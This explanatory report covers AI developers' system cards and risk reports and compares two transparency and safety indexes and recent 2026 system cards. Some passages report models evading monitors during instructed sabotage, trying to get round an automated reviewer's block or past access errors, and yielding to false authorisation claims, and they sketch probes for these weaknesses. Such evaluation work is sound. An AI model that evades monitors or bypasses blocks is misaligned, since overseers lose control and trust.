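# Transparency reports from AI developers as a basis for independent safety evaluation

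## What developers publish and how outside evaluators can use it

AI developers publish documents that describe what each model they release is for, how they tested it, which dangers they found and which safeguards they added. Outside evaluators from government institutes, universities, charities and private firms read these documents to help them judge whether a model is safe. Developers run many of their tests before anyone else has access to the model, so their own account is often the only evidence outsiders have about that period.

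"Transparency report" is a loose name for any such document, but it also has narrower meanings. California law uses the term for one specific document that certain developers must publish. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, uses it on *Deployment safety*, the web page that collects its safety documents, to refer to reports on data requests, content moderation and child safety.

### The main documents

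Five kinds of document matter most to an evaluator. The developer itself writes all of them.

| Document | When it appears | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Model card | With the model | Intended uses, test results and known limits, often in a few pages |
| System card | With the model's release; the developer may correct or extend it later | Safety tests and safeguards for a model as released, usually at length |
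| Risk report | At intervals of months, whether or not a new model is due | An argument, claim by claim, about how large the risk from the developer's models is, including their use inside the company |
| Safety framework | As standing rules, which the developer revises from time to time | The risks the developer tests for, the thresholds it sets and what it does when a model crosses one |
| Company-wide responsible AI report | Yearly, or as a web page that the company updates | Policies, oversight and certifications across the whole company |

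The model card is the oldest of these. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, most of them at Google, proposed it in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018) and presented the idea at a conference in January 2019. They were reacting to failures that came to light only after companies had put their systems to use. For example, the graduate student Joy Buolamwini found that commercial face recognition systems could not detect her face, and her later research with others showed that such systems made more errors on darker-skinned women. The proposed card was one or two pages long, with nine sections running from basic details and intended use to test results and caveats. Above all, Mitchell and colleagues wanted developers to break results down by group, and by combinations of groups such as age and sex, so that buyers could compare models before choosing one. They conceded that developers would not have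 to reveal proprietary training techniques, and that a full account of the training data might be impossible in practice.

A model card gives little information about what happens once a company builds the model into a larger system. Meta (2022) gave this as its reason for publishing a prototype "system card", which explained how Instagram ranks the posts in a user's feed. Meta gave the example of two image classifiers that both predict what a picture shows, where one can help flag harmful content and the other can help recommend posts. A card about the classifier alone omits this difference.

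OpenAI and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, then adopted the name "system card" for a rather different document, a long account of the safety testing of a new model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 runs past 200 pages and covers seven areas, including cyberattacks, weapons and the model's possible welfare. The 2018 concession on training data is still visible in the card, which describes a proprietary mix of public internet material, public and private datasets and synthetic data. Other companies do similar work under other titles. *Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025) counted 22 system cards from Meta for its Facebook and Instagram systems, and noted that Microsoft publishes "Transparency Notes" while Google mostly keeps to model cards. It found no standard format, so a document's title is a poor guide to its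 contents.

Anthropic developed the risk report. The first, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), was practice for future obligations under the company's own rules. It was released with two reviews, one internal and one by METR, an outside evaluation group. The first regular edition, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026), defends numbered claims about each danger in turn. The August edition was 186 pages long, and the company publishes a new one every three to six months, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). Each edition covers all of Anthropic's models as of a cut-off date. The system card for a new model explains how that model changes the latest assessment, so an evaluator who reads only the card misses the argument behind that assessment.

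Both kinds of document rely on the developer's safety framework, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy or OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes the usual procedure. Developers first test whether a model has reached a capability threshold, such as the ability to give substantial help with building a biological weapon. If it has, they add safeguards, test those, and decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

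Company-wide reports are the least useful for judging any one model. For instance, Anthropic's page on its voluntary commitments lists a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation. The certificate is evidence about Anthropic's management, but not about whether a particular chatbot will explain to a child how to buy alcohol.

### The model and the product

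The chatbot example depends on the distinction between a model and a product, which evaluators have to keep in mind. A product is what people use, and it consists of a model together with its settings, filters, age limits, memory and interface. Sidhpurwala and colleagues use a common comparison in which the model is an engine and the system around it is the rest of the car.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. People can use the model in ChatGPT or in apps that other companies build through a programming interface. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (OpenAI, 2026) describes two layers of protection for users whom OpenAI knows or predicts to be under 18. The first is training that teaches the model, among other things, to avoid romantic role-play with these users. The second is in the system around the model and consists of limits on sensitive content, reminders to take a break from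 ChatGPT, and tools for parents. A company that builds its own app chooses the instructions and filters around the model, so the app has nothing like the second layer unless someone builds it.

The test scores in the card differ in the same way. OpenAI ran its main safety benchmark and its jailbreak tests, which use prompts written to get around a model's training to refuse, without system-level safeguards. It switched the under-18 protections on for the under-18 tests. The main benchmark therefore omits filters that a teenager would encounter, and the under-18 scores include protections that another company's app may lack. Neither measures how often the age prediction misclassifies a fifteen-year-old as an adult.

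Anthropic releases one set of trained weights under two names. Fable 5.1 is for general use. Mythos 5.1 has looser safeguards in biology and cybersecurity, and Anthropic gives direct access only to people and organisations it has vetted. When the company tested the model on its consumer site, the safety instructions it places before each conversation improved the handling of harmful requests. A tester using the programming interface without those instructions could expect the model to handle such requests worse than it does for an ordinary user of the site.

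### What a report can do for an evaluator

Outside testing cannot reveal some facts about a developer's safeguards. Anthropic runs filters meant to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. In August 2026 it disclosed that from May 2025 to April 2026 those filters had not run on its human feedback platforms, where contractors converse with models and rate their answers. Roughly 50,000 people had access and produced about 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). The setting that disabled blocking also disabled logging. Testing through an ordinary customer account would not have exposed these problems, because the contractors reached the models by a different route.

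Anthropic later used one of its models to screen every human message from the period. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts, and all but 62 came from the company's own teams or from deliberate attack exercises. Staff read the remaining 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. Outsiders have to trust this finding, because Anthropic's own model and staff did the review. The company's report of the gap itself is more credible, because it had little to gain by inventing one.

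Admitted weaknesses are also a good starting point for an evaluator with a small budget. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 accepts unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than an earlier model, Claude Opus 5, and that under pressure it more often goes along with instructions to assert minor falsehoods. A tester could follow up by posing as an administrator without offering proof, or by instructing the model to misstate something trivial and then raising the stakes step by step. OpenAI reported that Astra has more control than its predecessor over what its written reasoning shows, and that it can sometimes evade the company's monitors when testers tell it to carry out sabotage. These findings affect the design of any test that relies on reading Astra's reasoning.

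Some published claims are precise enough to check. One risk for models that browse the web or read files is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in the material. OpenAI reported that Astra withstood 99.79% of such attacks in its internal tests, up from 96.23%, so failures fell from about 38 per thousand attacks to about 2. An outside evaluator can test whether the failure rate stays near that level on a separate collection of attacks. The phrase "significantly more robust", which OpenAI uses in the card's overview, is much harder to test.

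### What a report cannot do by itself

The 99.79% score may partly reflect training on similar attacks. The test attacks came from GPT-Red, OpenAI's automated attacker, and OpenAI also uses the GPT-Red approach to train the model to resist attacks. OpenAI knows about this problem. In one set of jailbreak tests, half the prompts came from an attacker that had supplied no training data, and the company also ran prompt injection tests with an outside firm, Gray Swan. But a reader of the card sees only the tests that OpenAI chose to run and publish. Anthropic likewise ran most of its evaluations in-house.

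The developer also interprets the results. In one of Anthropic's tests, a version of Mythos 5.1 without its usual safeguards ran simulated influence campaigns and scored within the range that the company associates with a threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test no longer distinguishes between strong models and its targets were simulated people. These reasons are fair, but someone else could have reported the same score as a warning.

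Wording matters most in the thresholds. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons used to cover AI that could "significantly help" a threat actor, and now covers AI that could "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. According to The Next Web, Anthropic says its models may significantly help relevant actors but do not meet the new threshold. An evaluator who reads only that a model is "below the threshold" would not learn that the threshold had changed.

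Omissions are harder to deal with than slanted wording. The filters were still off for contractors when Anthropic published its February 2026 risk report, and the company later acknowledged that it had not considered the feedback platforms as a source of risk. A reader could have checked every claim in the report without finding this gap. Anthropic has since corrected its February risk rating from "very low" to "low" and said the discovery pointed to an "increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us".

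### Confirming an assessment and testing the claim another way

An outside evaluator's options for addressing these limits depend on the kind of assessment. The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes three functions, which it calls confirmation, robustness and supplementation. The Forum's example of a safety claim, that a model "cannot meaningfully assist with biological weapons development", helps show how they differ.

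To confirm the developer's assessment, an assessor stays within the developer's method. That can mean running the same tests again with the same prompts and scoring. It can mean asking whether a quiz about pathogens measures the ability to make a weapon or only a general knowledge of microbiology. Or the assessor can trace the reasoning from the evidence to the conclusion and look for weak steps. The Forum suggests concentrating reruns on results that are surprising, critical to safety or close to a threshold. Anthropic's card has a result of that last kind: Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 on a long virology task where the company treats anything above 0.80 as notable. (A score of 0.79 would probably have changed little in practice, since Anthropic already applies the matching safeguards as a precaution.)

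The Forum uses "robustness" to mean testing the same claim by methods that the assessor chooses. An outside group might bring its own tasks or attack the safeguards as a determined criminal would. The developer's mistakes then do not carry over. Rerunning a badly designed test should give the same misleading score, but a different test might expose the problem. This takes more time and more hands-on access, and if the two results disagree, someone still has to work out whether the model or the method explains the difference.

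Supplementation adds outside expertise or staff to the developer's own testing. The Forum notes that it is more about designing tests in specialised fields or adding capacity at busy times than about evaluating safety claims. Anthropic's partnership with Dyno Therapeutics, which supplied a test of RNA design and results from 57 human participants, seems to be an example. Such work can improve an assessment considerably, but readers cannot conclude from the words "external partner" in a system card that anyone independent checked the conclusion.

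The Frontier Model Forum concedes that documents show how a developer intends its safeguards to work, which may differ from how they work in practice. This limits what evaluators can confirm from documents, including in the contractor case. Evaluators need access to live systems to find filters that someone has switched off, and this is the main argument for embedded assessors, who work inside the developer.

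The Forum represents the firms that outsiders would be assessing, and its account reflects those firms' interests. In that account, developers engage assessors at the times and depths they expect to be most productive, assessors receive only the minimum information necessary, and outside work never replaces internal processes. The Forum's three categories are still useful, but an evaluator has no reason to assume the industry is neutral about who decides when outsiders come in and how much they see.

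### Three questions for every case

Whatever the document, an evaluator can put three questions to it: what is disclosed, can it be compared, and can it be checked?

Outside evaluators can use developers' reports partly by checking what they leave out. Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues (*EvalCards*, 2025) reviewed 68 papers on how developers report evaluations, then tried to fill in a short standard summary for three models. For Qwen3-4B-Base, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, the entries for safety evaluations and outside risk assessments stayed empty. For a version of OLMo 2, from the Allen Institute for AI, they could enter one safety score, 80.6, but not the metric behind it.

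Scores can be hard to compare even within one company. Anthropic updated the software for a virology test and reported old and new scores for two earlier models. Opus 5 led Mythos 5 by 0.59 to 0.56 under the old version, but Mythos 5 led by 0.59 to 0.55 under the new one. Anthropic reasonably considers such differences too small to matter, so nobody should rank models on gaps of that size. OpenAI warns readers against direct comparison with scores in its older cards. It also corrected the results of a health benchmark that it had misconfigured, 19 days after publishing the Astra card, so it can matter when an evaluator read a card. Comparing scores between companies is harder still, because each picks its own tests, prompts and scoring rules.

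To check a developer's claim, outside evaluators need the exact version of the model, the prompts, the scoring method and enough access to run tests. Dhar and colleagues propose adding a published procedure for challenging a claim, in which a named team has to respond and a challenge that proves right leads to a correction or further testing.

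## Stanford's transparency index: scoring thirteen developers on what they disclose

Since 2023, researchers from Stanford and other US universities have put the same questions to AI developers for the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which makes the developers easier to compare. Foundation models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, are large models trained on broad data and adapted by companies to many uses. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) is the third edition. It came out in December 2025 and scores thirteen companies. There seems to be no 2026 edition so far.

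The researchers give developers credit for disclosing information, whether or not it is reassuring, so a high score is not evidence that a model is safe.

### How a company wins a point

The index has 100 indicators. 34 cover what goes into a model, such as data, labour and computing power, and 30 cover the model itself, including its capabilities, its risks and how the company releases it. The other 36 cover what happens after release, such as who uses the model and how the company enforces its rules. Each indicator comes with a definition, notes on what counts as an answer and an invented example of a good answer. A company gets one point or none for each indicator, so disclosing how much water the final training run used counts as much as publishing the results of risk tests.

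A company can earn some points by admitting that it does nothing. Each company's file, such as the *OpenAI Transparency Report* from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), includes the scoring notes. One indicator covers measures against theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. The researchers award the point if the company describes specific security steps or states that it has none, so a company that admitted leaving its weights unguarded would score as well on this indicator as one that described excellent security.

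In April 2025 the researchers asked 23 companies to each submit a file answering every indicator. Seven agreed, down from 14 the year before. They had four weeks to submit their files and could request up to two more. Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia were among those that declined, and one company said its team was too busy.

The researchers then wrote files themselves for six companies they thought too important to leave out, using websites, code repositories, model cards, papers and filings with regulators. They also used an AI agent built on Claude 4, one of the models under review, to gather information. On average, the agent found extra information for 13 indicators per company and missed information for 8 that the humans had found. It also returned material that only looked relevant, so the researchers had to check everything it found.

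Two researchers independently scored each company on each indicator. They agreed 89.4% of the time and settled the remaining 138 cases by discussion. Every company, including those that had not taken part, then received its provisional scores and had a week to send a first response. Many followed up with emails and calls. On average, companies clarified, corrected or added to their answers on about 19 indicators and gained nearly 10 points, though AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, gained 19 points.

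### The results

| Company | Model | Who wrote the file | Total (of 100) | Risks and safeguards (of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Granite 3.3 | Company | 95 | 9 |
| Writer | Palmyra X5 | Company | 72 | 4 |
| AI21 Labs | Jamba 1.6 | Company | 66 | 6 |
| Anthropic | Claude 4 | Researchers | 46 | 7 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 | Company | 41 | 3 |
| Amazon | Nova Premier | Company | 39 | 5 |
| OpenAI | o3 | Company | 35 | 7 |
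| DeepSeek | R1 | Researchers | 32 | 2 |
| Meta | Llama 4 | Company | 31 | 1 |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3 | Researchers | 26 | 0 |
| Mistral | Medium 3 | Researchers | 18 | 1 |
| Midjourney | V7 | Researchers | 14 | 0 |
| xAI | Grok 3 | Researchers | 14 | 0 |

The mean of the thirteen developers' scores is 40.69. The project's website, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), correctly rounds this to 41, while the paper's abstract gives 40. The paper also gives two different scores each for Anthropic (46 and 43) and Meta (31 and 28). Only the higher scores, 46 and 31, fit a mean of 40.69. The table's totals for DeepSeek and Alibaba follow from their average of 29 and the number of indicators on which they differ.

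The last column gives each developer's score on the ten indicators that bear most directly on safety, five about risks and five about the safeguards that developers build into a model. Writer, which sells AI to businesses, comes second overall but earns only 4 of these 10 points. OpenAI's total is less than half of Writer's, but it earns 7 of the 10, the same as Anthropic. For an evaluator who wants to know about safety testing, these indicators are more useful than the totals.

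Companies disclose the least about training data. They earned an average of 15% of the available points on the data's size, languages and subject matter, and on whether outsiders can see or rebuild it. They earned 25% on how people use their models, 26% on computing power and environmental impact, and 29% on who the users are and what effects the models have. They scored much higher on subjects that customers and lawyers care about, such as acceptable-use rules (69%).

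Wan and colleagues point to copyright lawsuits as one reason developers withhold information about data, and to competition as a reason they withhold information about computing power. Google also cites competition in its file, arguing that exact figures on computing power, combined with other details, could help competitors and attackers work out its methods. In its own file, Anthropic uses one identical sentence about proprietary information for 27 of the 100 indicators.

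These pressures do not fully explain the scores, because IBM scored all 34 points for disclosing what goes into a model, while Mistral and Midjourney scored none. But IBM may have less to protect. It puts the cost of its Granite 3 8B model at about $10 million, and the developers that disclose the least about computing power are those whose models are thought to use the most. The three top scorers also sell mainly to businesses, which have reason to ask questions because they take on some of the risk when they build on someone else's model.

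### Why the fall from 58 is hard to read

The mean score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 41 in 2025. The researchers changed most of the indicators in 2025, so the drop that year doesn't necessarily mean AI companies became much more secretive. The researchers kept only 9 of the 100 indicators, wrote 55 from scratch and made the other 36 by rewriting, splitting or merging old ones.

Many of the revised criteria are stricter. In earlier editions, a company could win a point for describing its model's capabilities, even in terms as vague as "text generation". Now it has to list the capabilities it specifically worked on in the later stages of training. A few criteria are more lenient. Companies now have to name only their five largest data sources, and they can win a point on energy use by explaining that their cloud provider has the figures.

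Four of the companies scored in 2025 were also new: Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI. They averaged 21.5, while the other nine averaged 49, so the newcomers account for about half of the 17-point fall.

The third change was in who wrote the files. In 2024 every company wrote its own and could include facts that had never been public. In 2025 the seven files written by companies averaged 54, and the six written by researchers averaged 25. Some of this gap probably reflects real secrecy, because the companies that submitted files also did better, 4.6 points to 3.5, on six indicators that depend on things anyone can find, such as released code or terms of use. Much of the rest comes from information only an insider could have supplied.

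Comparing only the nine companies scored in both editions is fairer, though it cannot correct for the new questions. AI21 Labs' score fell somewhat, and the average for the other eight fell from about 53 to about 47. Among those eight, Mistral lost 37 points and Meta 29, while IBM gained 31 and Writer 16.

Some companies have clearly withdrawn information, though. In 2024 AI21 Labs disclosed that it had trained its model on 1.2 trillion tokens (pieces of text, usually a word or part of one), but in 2025 it gave no figure. OpenAI stopped naming Microsoft Azure as its source of computing power. Meta's technical report for Llama 2 listed the kinds of content the model should not produce, but Meta released no technical report for Llama 4. These examples are better evidence of growing secrecy than the change in the mean.

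### A zero for OpenAI: where the training data comes from

The first indicator in Stanford CRFM's file on OpenAI shows how strict the scoring can be. It covers the methods a developer uses to acquire data. The notes list seven possibilities:

- using existing public datasets
- crawling the web
- using data from the company's own products
- licensing data from others
- having people create or label data
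- having models generate data
- anything else

OpenAI answered with a passage from the system card for o3 and o4-mini. It said it had trained the models on "diverse datasets", including information publicly available on the internet, information from partners, and information that "our users or human trainers and researchers provide or generate". The researchers gave this a 0, saying that it describes some methods but leaves the exact ones unclear.

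OpenAI's answer leaves several items on the list unclear. Information from the internet could come from ready-made datasets, OpenAI's own crawling or both. Partners might license their data or share it on other terms. OpenAI mentions users and human trainers, but not whether other models generated any of the data. The word "including" also leaves room for sources that OpenAI did not mention.

The researchers' invented example of a good answer is only two sentences long. In the first, a company reports that it crawls the web, licenses data and generates data with models. In the second, it reports that people do not create new data for it and that it does not use data from its other products. The second sentence matters most because it states which sources the company does not use. OpenAI could have met this standard without naming any partner or dataset.

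Still, the 0 makes OpenAI look more secretive on this subject than it is. Two indicators later, OpenAI earns its only point out of the 34 for what goes into a model, by naming its web crawler, GPTBot, and explaining how website owners can block it. A reader of the whole file therefore knows that OpenAI crawls the web. The researchers can give only a 0 or a 1, so they cannot distinguish a partial answer from a refusal, and the text of the files is more useful to an evaluator than the scores.

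### Safety tests that outsiders cannot repeat

Twelve of the thirteen companies, all but Midjourney, reported results from tests of their model's capabilities when they released it. But only AI21 Labs and IBM published the code and prompts that an outsider would need to repeat those tests.

Far fewer companies report tests of risk. Only AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI tested for risks before release and published the results at the time, and only IBM made its tests repeatable. Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI also published evidence of how well their safeguards work, but outsiders cannot reproduce it. Wan and colleagues plausibly suggest that companies report less about risk because good capability scores help to sell a model, while risk results could be used against the company in court.

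To earn the point for reproducibility, a company has to make every risk test repeatable. OpenAI earned a separate point for publishing risk results, since its system card has figures on disallowed content, jailbreaks, bias and other subjects. It also claimed the reproducibility point because it had released two collections of testing code and prompts. The researchers refused, since these did not seem to cover some of the risk tests, such as the "Cyber Range", in which a model attempts a simulated attack on a network.

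That is a lot to ask. Prompts from a test on biological weapons might be dangerous to publish, and any published test can end up in the training data of later models. These are reasons to share such tests privately with outside evaluators, but a company that did so would still get a 0. (OpenAI did name outside testers, and lost a different point for not giving the terms of their work.)

None of the thirteen companies adequately disclosed how much its test questions overlapped with its training data. If the questions were in the training data, a good score may show only that the model memorized the answers. Without this information, the published test results are harder to interpret.

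The researchers score whether a company reports its tests, so a company can score well by reporting easy tests thoroughly. IBM received all five points for risks, and the results the researchers quote from its file cover seven kinds of harm: explicit content, deception, discrimination, harmful information, violence, substance abuse and leaks of personal information. The list doesn't mention biological weapons or cyberattacks by name. Anthropic and OpenAI test for both and received three points each.

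### Grading safety: the AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, tries to grade safety practices themselves. The latest edition of its *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) covers nine companies. The institute's staff collected evidence up to 3 June on 37 indicators in six areas. They used model cards, research papers, benchmark results, policy documents, news reports and a survey they sent to the companies.

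Seven outside experts then read the evidence and gave each company a letter grade in each area. They included Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and Sneha Revanur, the founder of the advocacy group Encode. The institute averaged their grades on the US scale, where an A is 4.0 and an F is 0.

| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
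|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
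| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

"Existential safety" covers plans for keeping control of AI systems far more capable than today's. Reviewers thought the industry's efforts here "entirely inadequate".

Letter grades can exaggerate small differences. OpenAI dropped from a C+ in the previous edition to a C, but its score of 2.28 is 0.02 short of a C+. xAI received an F with a score 0.05 short of a D-.

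The Future of Life Institute judges the quality of a company's safety framework, which the Stanford index does not do. A company can publish a framework and still get a bad grade from the institute because the framework is weak. The Stanford researchers would normally award a point for a clearly stated threshold, however high the company set it. The institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had all published fuller frameworks, some of which lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear account of who decides. The first four had also weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause development if their models approached certain danger points.

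Outsiders cannot retrace this judgment, because each reviewer decides how to weigh the evidence and the Future of Life Institute keeps individual grades confidential. Anyone can read why OpenAI got a 0 for its data methods and disagree, but outsiders cannot tell whether Anthropic's C+ for risk assessment reflects broad agreement or a split between a few high grades and a few low ones. The institute is also not neutral about policy, having launched a multimillion-dollar campaign for AI regulation in February 2026.

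Eight companies appear in both Stanford's index and the Future of Life Institute's safety index, if Google and Google DeepMind count as one. The two indexes rank them in broadly similar order, with Anthropic first in both and xAI and Mistral near the bottom. The largest difference is DeepSeek, which comes fourth of the eight for disclosure and seventh for safety. The similarity might mean that careful companies also tend to be open, or that both methods favour companies that produce a lot of documents. IBM would be a useful test of the two explanations, but the Future of Life Institute does not grade it.

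### Do the indexes reward paperwork?

Within days of the Stanford index's first edition, Lambert, Gyges and colleagues (2023) argued in *How the Foundation Model Transparency Index Distorts Transparency* that the index misrepresents what it measures, which in their view is how well a company has documented a commercial product. They published the critique on the blog of EleutherAI, a research group that builds open models. Nathan Lambert defines transparency as openness in good faith.

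The 2025 results give this objection some support. DeepSeek lets anyone download and study R1, which many researchers find far more useful than a policy document, but releasing the weights earns only one point out of 100. Writer keeps its model closed and scores more than twice as high as DeepSeek. Wan and colleagues respond that openness differs from transparency because a company can release a model's weights and disclose almost nothing about how it made them. They also find that companies with open models tend to be more transparent. The five such companies averaged 50 points, against 35 for the other eight.

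The researchers tightened the indicators because companies had previously earned some points for statements that were no use to anyone. The researchers now call a test reproducible only if the company has published working code and prompts. Lambert was one of the outside reviewers of the new indicators.

But scores still depend heavily on how much effort companies put in, as Wan and colleagues acknowledge. Companies gained almost 10 points on average by responding to their provisional scores, and a company with staff available to do this will score higher than an equally open one without them. The Stanford centre behind the index also has partnerships with Google and with IBM, the top scorer. The researchers state that these did not affect the results, and anyone can check the scoring using the published files.

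The Future of Life Institute's reviewers have a stronger answer to the objection, since they can discount documents they do not believe. The institute warns that companies' stated commitments are "an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice", and its grades are consistent with this. xAI has published a safety framework and gets a D in that area, while Z.ai, a Chinese developer, has published none and gets a D-. Even so, the institute lists ways companies could raise their grades "with relatively modest effort", and for four of the nine companies, these include publishing a framework.

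Neither group of assessors tests how a company's safeguards work day to day. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) cautions that the grades do not certify how safely any model performs in use. Anthropic placed first, for example, but the reviewers graded it without knowing about the gap in its bioweapon filters, which the company disclosed two months after the institute stopped collecting evidence.

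## System cards of the leading models compared

Company scores are of limited use for judging one model or choosing between two. For that, evaluators start with the models' own system cards, which the leading developers organize so differently that even finding matching sections takes effort.

### Four recent cards

Anthropic announced its newest models on 9 November 2026 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The system card was available by 11 November, when the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) reviewed it section by section in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. OpenAI published its card for GPT-6 Astra on the day it released the model. Google's counterpart is the *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), and xAI published the *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) in April.

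| Developer and model | Date of the card | Main risks covered |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | By 11 November 2026, for a release on 9 November | Biological threats, autonomy, cyberattacks, harmful requests, influence campaigns, prompt injection, model welfare |
| Google, Gemini 4 Argon | October 2026, for a general release on 13 October | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control |
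| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026, the day of release | Harmful requests, users under 18, jailbreaks, prompt injection, mental health, false statements, disobedience and deception by the model, cyberattacks |
| xAI, Grok 4.20 | 7 April 2026 | Malicious use, loss of control, the same four kinds of weapon, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation |

Google and xAI name nearly the same severe risks but sort them differently. Google treats weapons as a form of misuse. xAI has separate sections on malicious use and dangerous capabilities, and puts weapons in the latter.

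Thresholds are harder to match across system cards than headings are. OpenAI reports that Astra is its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cyberattacks. By OpenAI's definition, a model at this level can, given suitable tools and access, find previously unknown security flaws and work out how to use them to attack a wide range of well-defended systems, without step-by-step human direction. Google assesses Argon against the "critical capability levels" in its own safety framework. Readers can't tell from the shared word "critical" which model is more dangerous.

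Anthropic's system cards have grown quickly. The card for Claude Opus and Sonnet had 122 pages in mid-2025, 36 of them on the most severe risks, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025). The June 2026 card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 had 319 pages, according to *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong whose author admits to skipping parts of the card. The chapter on severe risks in Google's report runs past page 90. OpenAI's card is a long web page without page numbers.

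Going by its contents pages, Google's report devotes about eleven pages to whether Argon reaches the critical levels for harmful manipulation, five to weapons and two to cyberattacks. The longer sections may contain more evidence, or their evidence may only have been harder to interpret.

Even a very long card may not be complete. Google DeepMind's *Frontier safety* explains that Google puts its full results in safety reports and only summaries in its model cards, so an evaluator who opens the Argon "model card" has the shorter of two documents. For a smaller model's acceptable uses, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* refers readers to the Gemini 3.6 Flash card. OpenAI describes GPT-6.1 Terra in an addendum to the Astra card. This saves the developers from repeating themselves, but someone who wants the whole case for one model may have to read several documents.

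Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all report work by outside testers. The Fable 5.2 card has a section on METR's assessment of Mythos 5.2's capabilities, and OpenAI gives results from Gray Swan. Google has a subsection on independent external testing for each of its three kinds of misuse, but no subsection with that title in its assessment of capability levels for loss of control. Anthropic credited the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) for its part in one virology test only in a correction two days after publishing the Fable 5 card.

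### Late, missing and changing cards

The best-known late card is for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google launched in late March 2025. On 9 April Fortune (2025) reported that Google had still not published a safety report, and that critics considered this a breach of promises it had made to the US government and at an international summit. The *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) is dated 16 April, about three weeks after the launch. Google held back the detailed technical report until the 2.5 series was generally available, and promised a separate report on dangerous capabilities "soon".

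Google published its card for Gemini 4 Argon more promptly. *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced the model on 30 September, and a second post with the same title (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced on 13 October that it was available to everyone. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page gives the card the same date. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), also published that day, described the company's approach to the model's safety and security.

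However, the list does not reliably show whether cards were published on time, because it gives only the date of the latest update. Gemini 2.5 Pro is listed under 27 June 2025, with no mention of the April card or the weeks when the model had none. Gemini 2.0 Pro has no card on the list because, according to a note, Google released it "as an experimental model only". That may justify a shorter card, but people outside the company could use the model, and an evaluator would want to know what Google had tested before releasing it.

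It is harder to tell whether a card is missing at OpenAI. In late November 2026, the eight recent updates on its safety page did not include a card for GPT-6.2, a newer model than Astra. The page shows only a short selection, and OpenAI often covers new versions in addenda, so the absence doesn't show that OpenAI published nothing, but it is a reason to ask the company.

OpenAI and Anthropic keep dated change logs at the top of their cards. OpenAI's log for Astra has six entries from September. On 9 September the company removed a chart comparing how often models reason about their graders, saying it wanted to reduce confusion. On 22 September it updated some of its alignment tests and put Astra's new results in an appendix, but left the old results in the main text. Anyone quoting these cards should save a copy and note the date.

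### What a reader can work out from the results

One of the best-documented results in OpenAI's card is for HealthBench Professional, a test of how well and how safely models help clinicians. Long answers tend to score higher on it, so OpenAI deducts 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000. Astra scored 68.2 before the deduction, with answers averaging 3,185 characters. The deduction for the extra 1,185 characters was about 3.5 points, which gives the published score of 64.7. Readers can check this arithmetic and, because the benchmark is public, run the test themselves.

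OpenAI used two of its own tests to check whether Astra respects restrictions, and it describes them in enough detail for others to build similar ones. In the first, an automated reviewer has just blocked a command from the model, which fails if it retries something similar or finds a way round the reviewer. GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, tried to get round the refusal in 5% of runs, and Astra never did. In the second, the model meets an obstacle such as an access error. Sol looked for a way past it in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. OpenAI built both tests after it had finished training Astra, so the model cannot have been trained on them.

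In a third set of tests, the model uses email, web browsers and sales software, where a mistake could leak data or spend money. OpenAI ran these tests with and without its confirmation policy, a set of instructions about when the model must ask the user for approval. The policy is on by default for users.

| | Without the policy | With the policy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, all unwanted outcomes | 18.8% | 8.0% |
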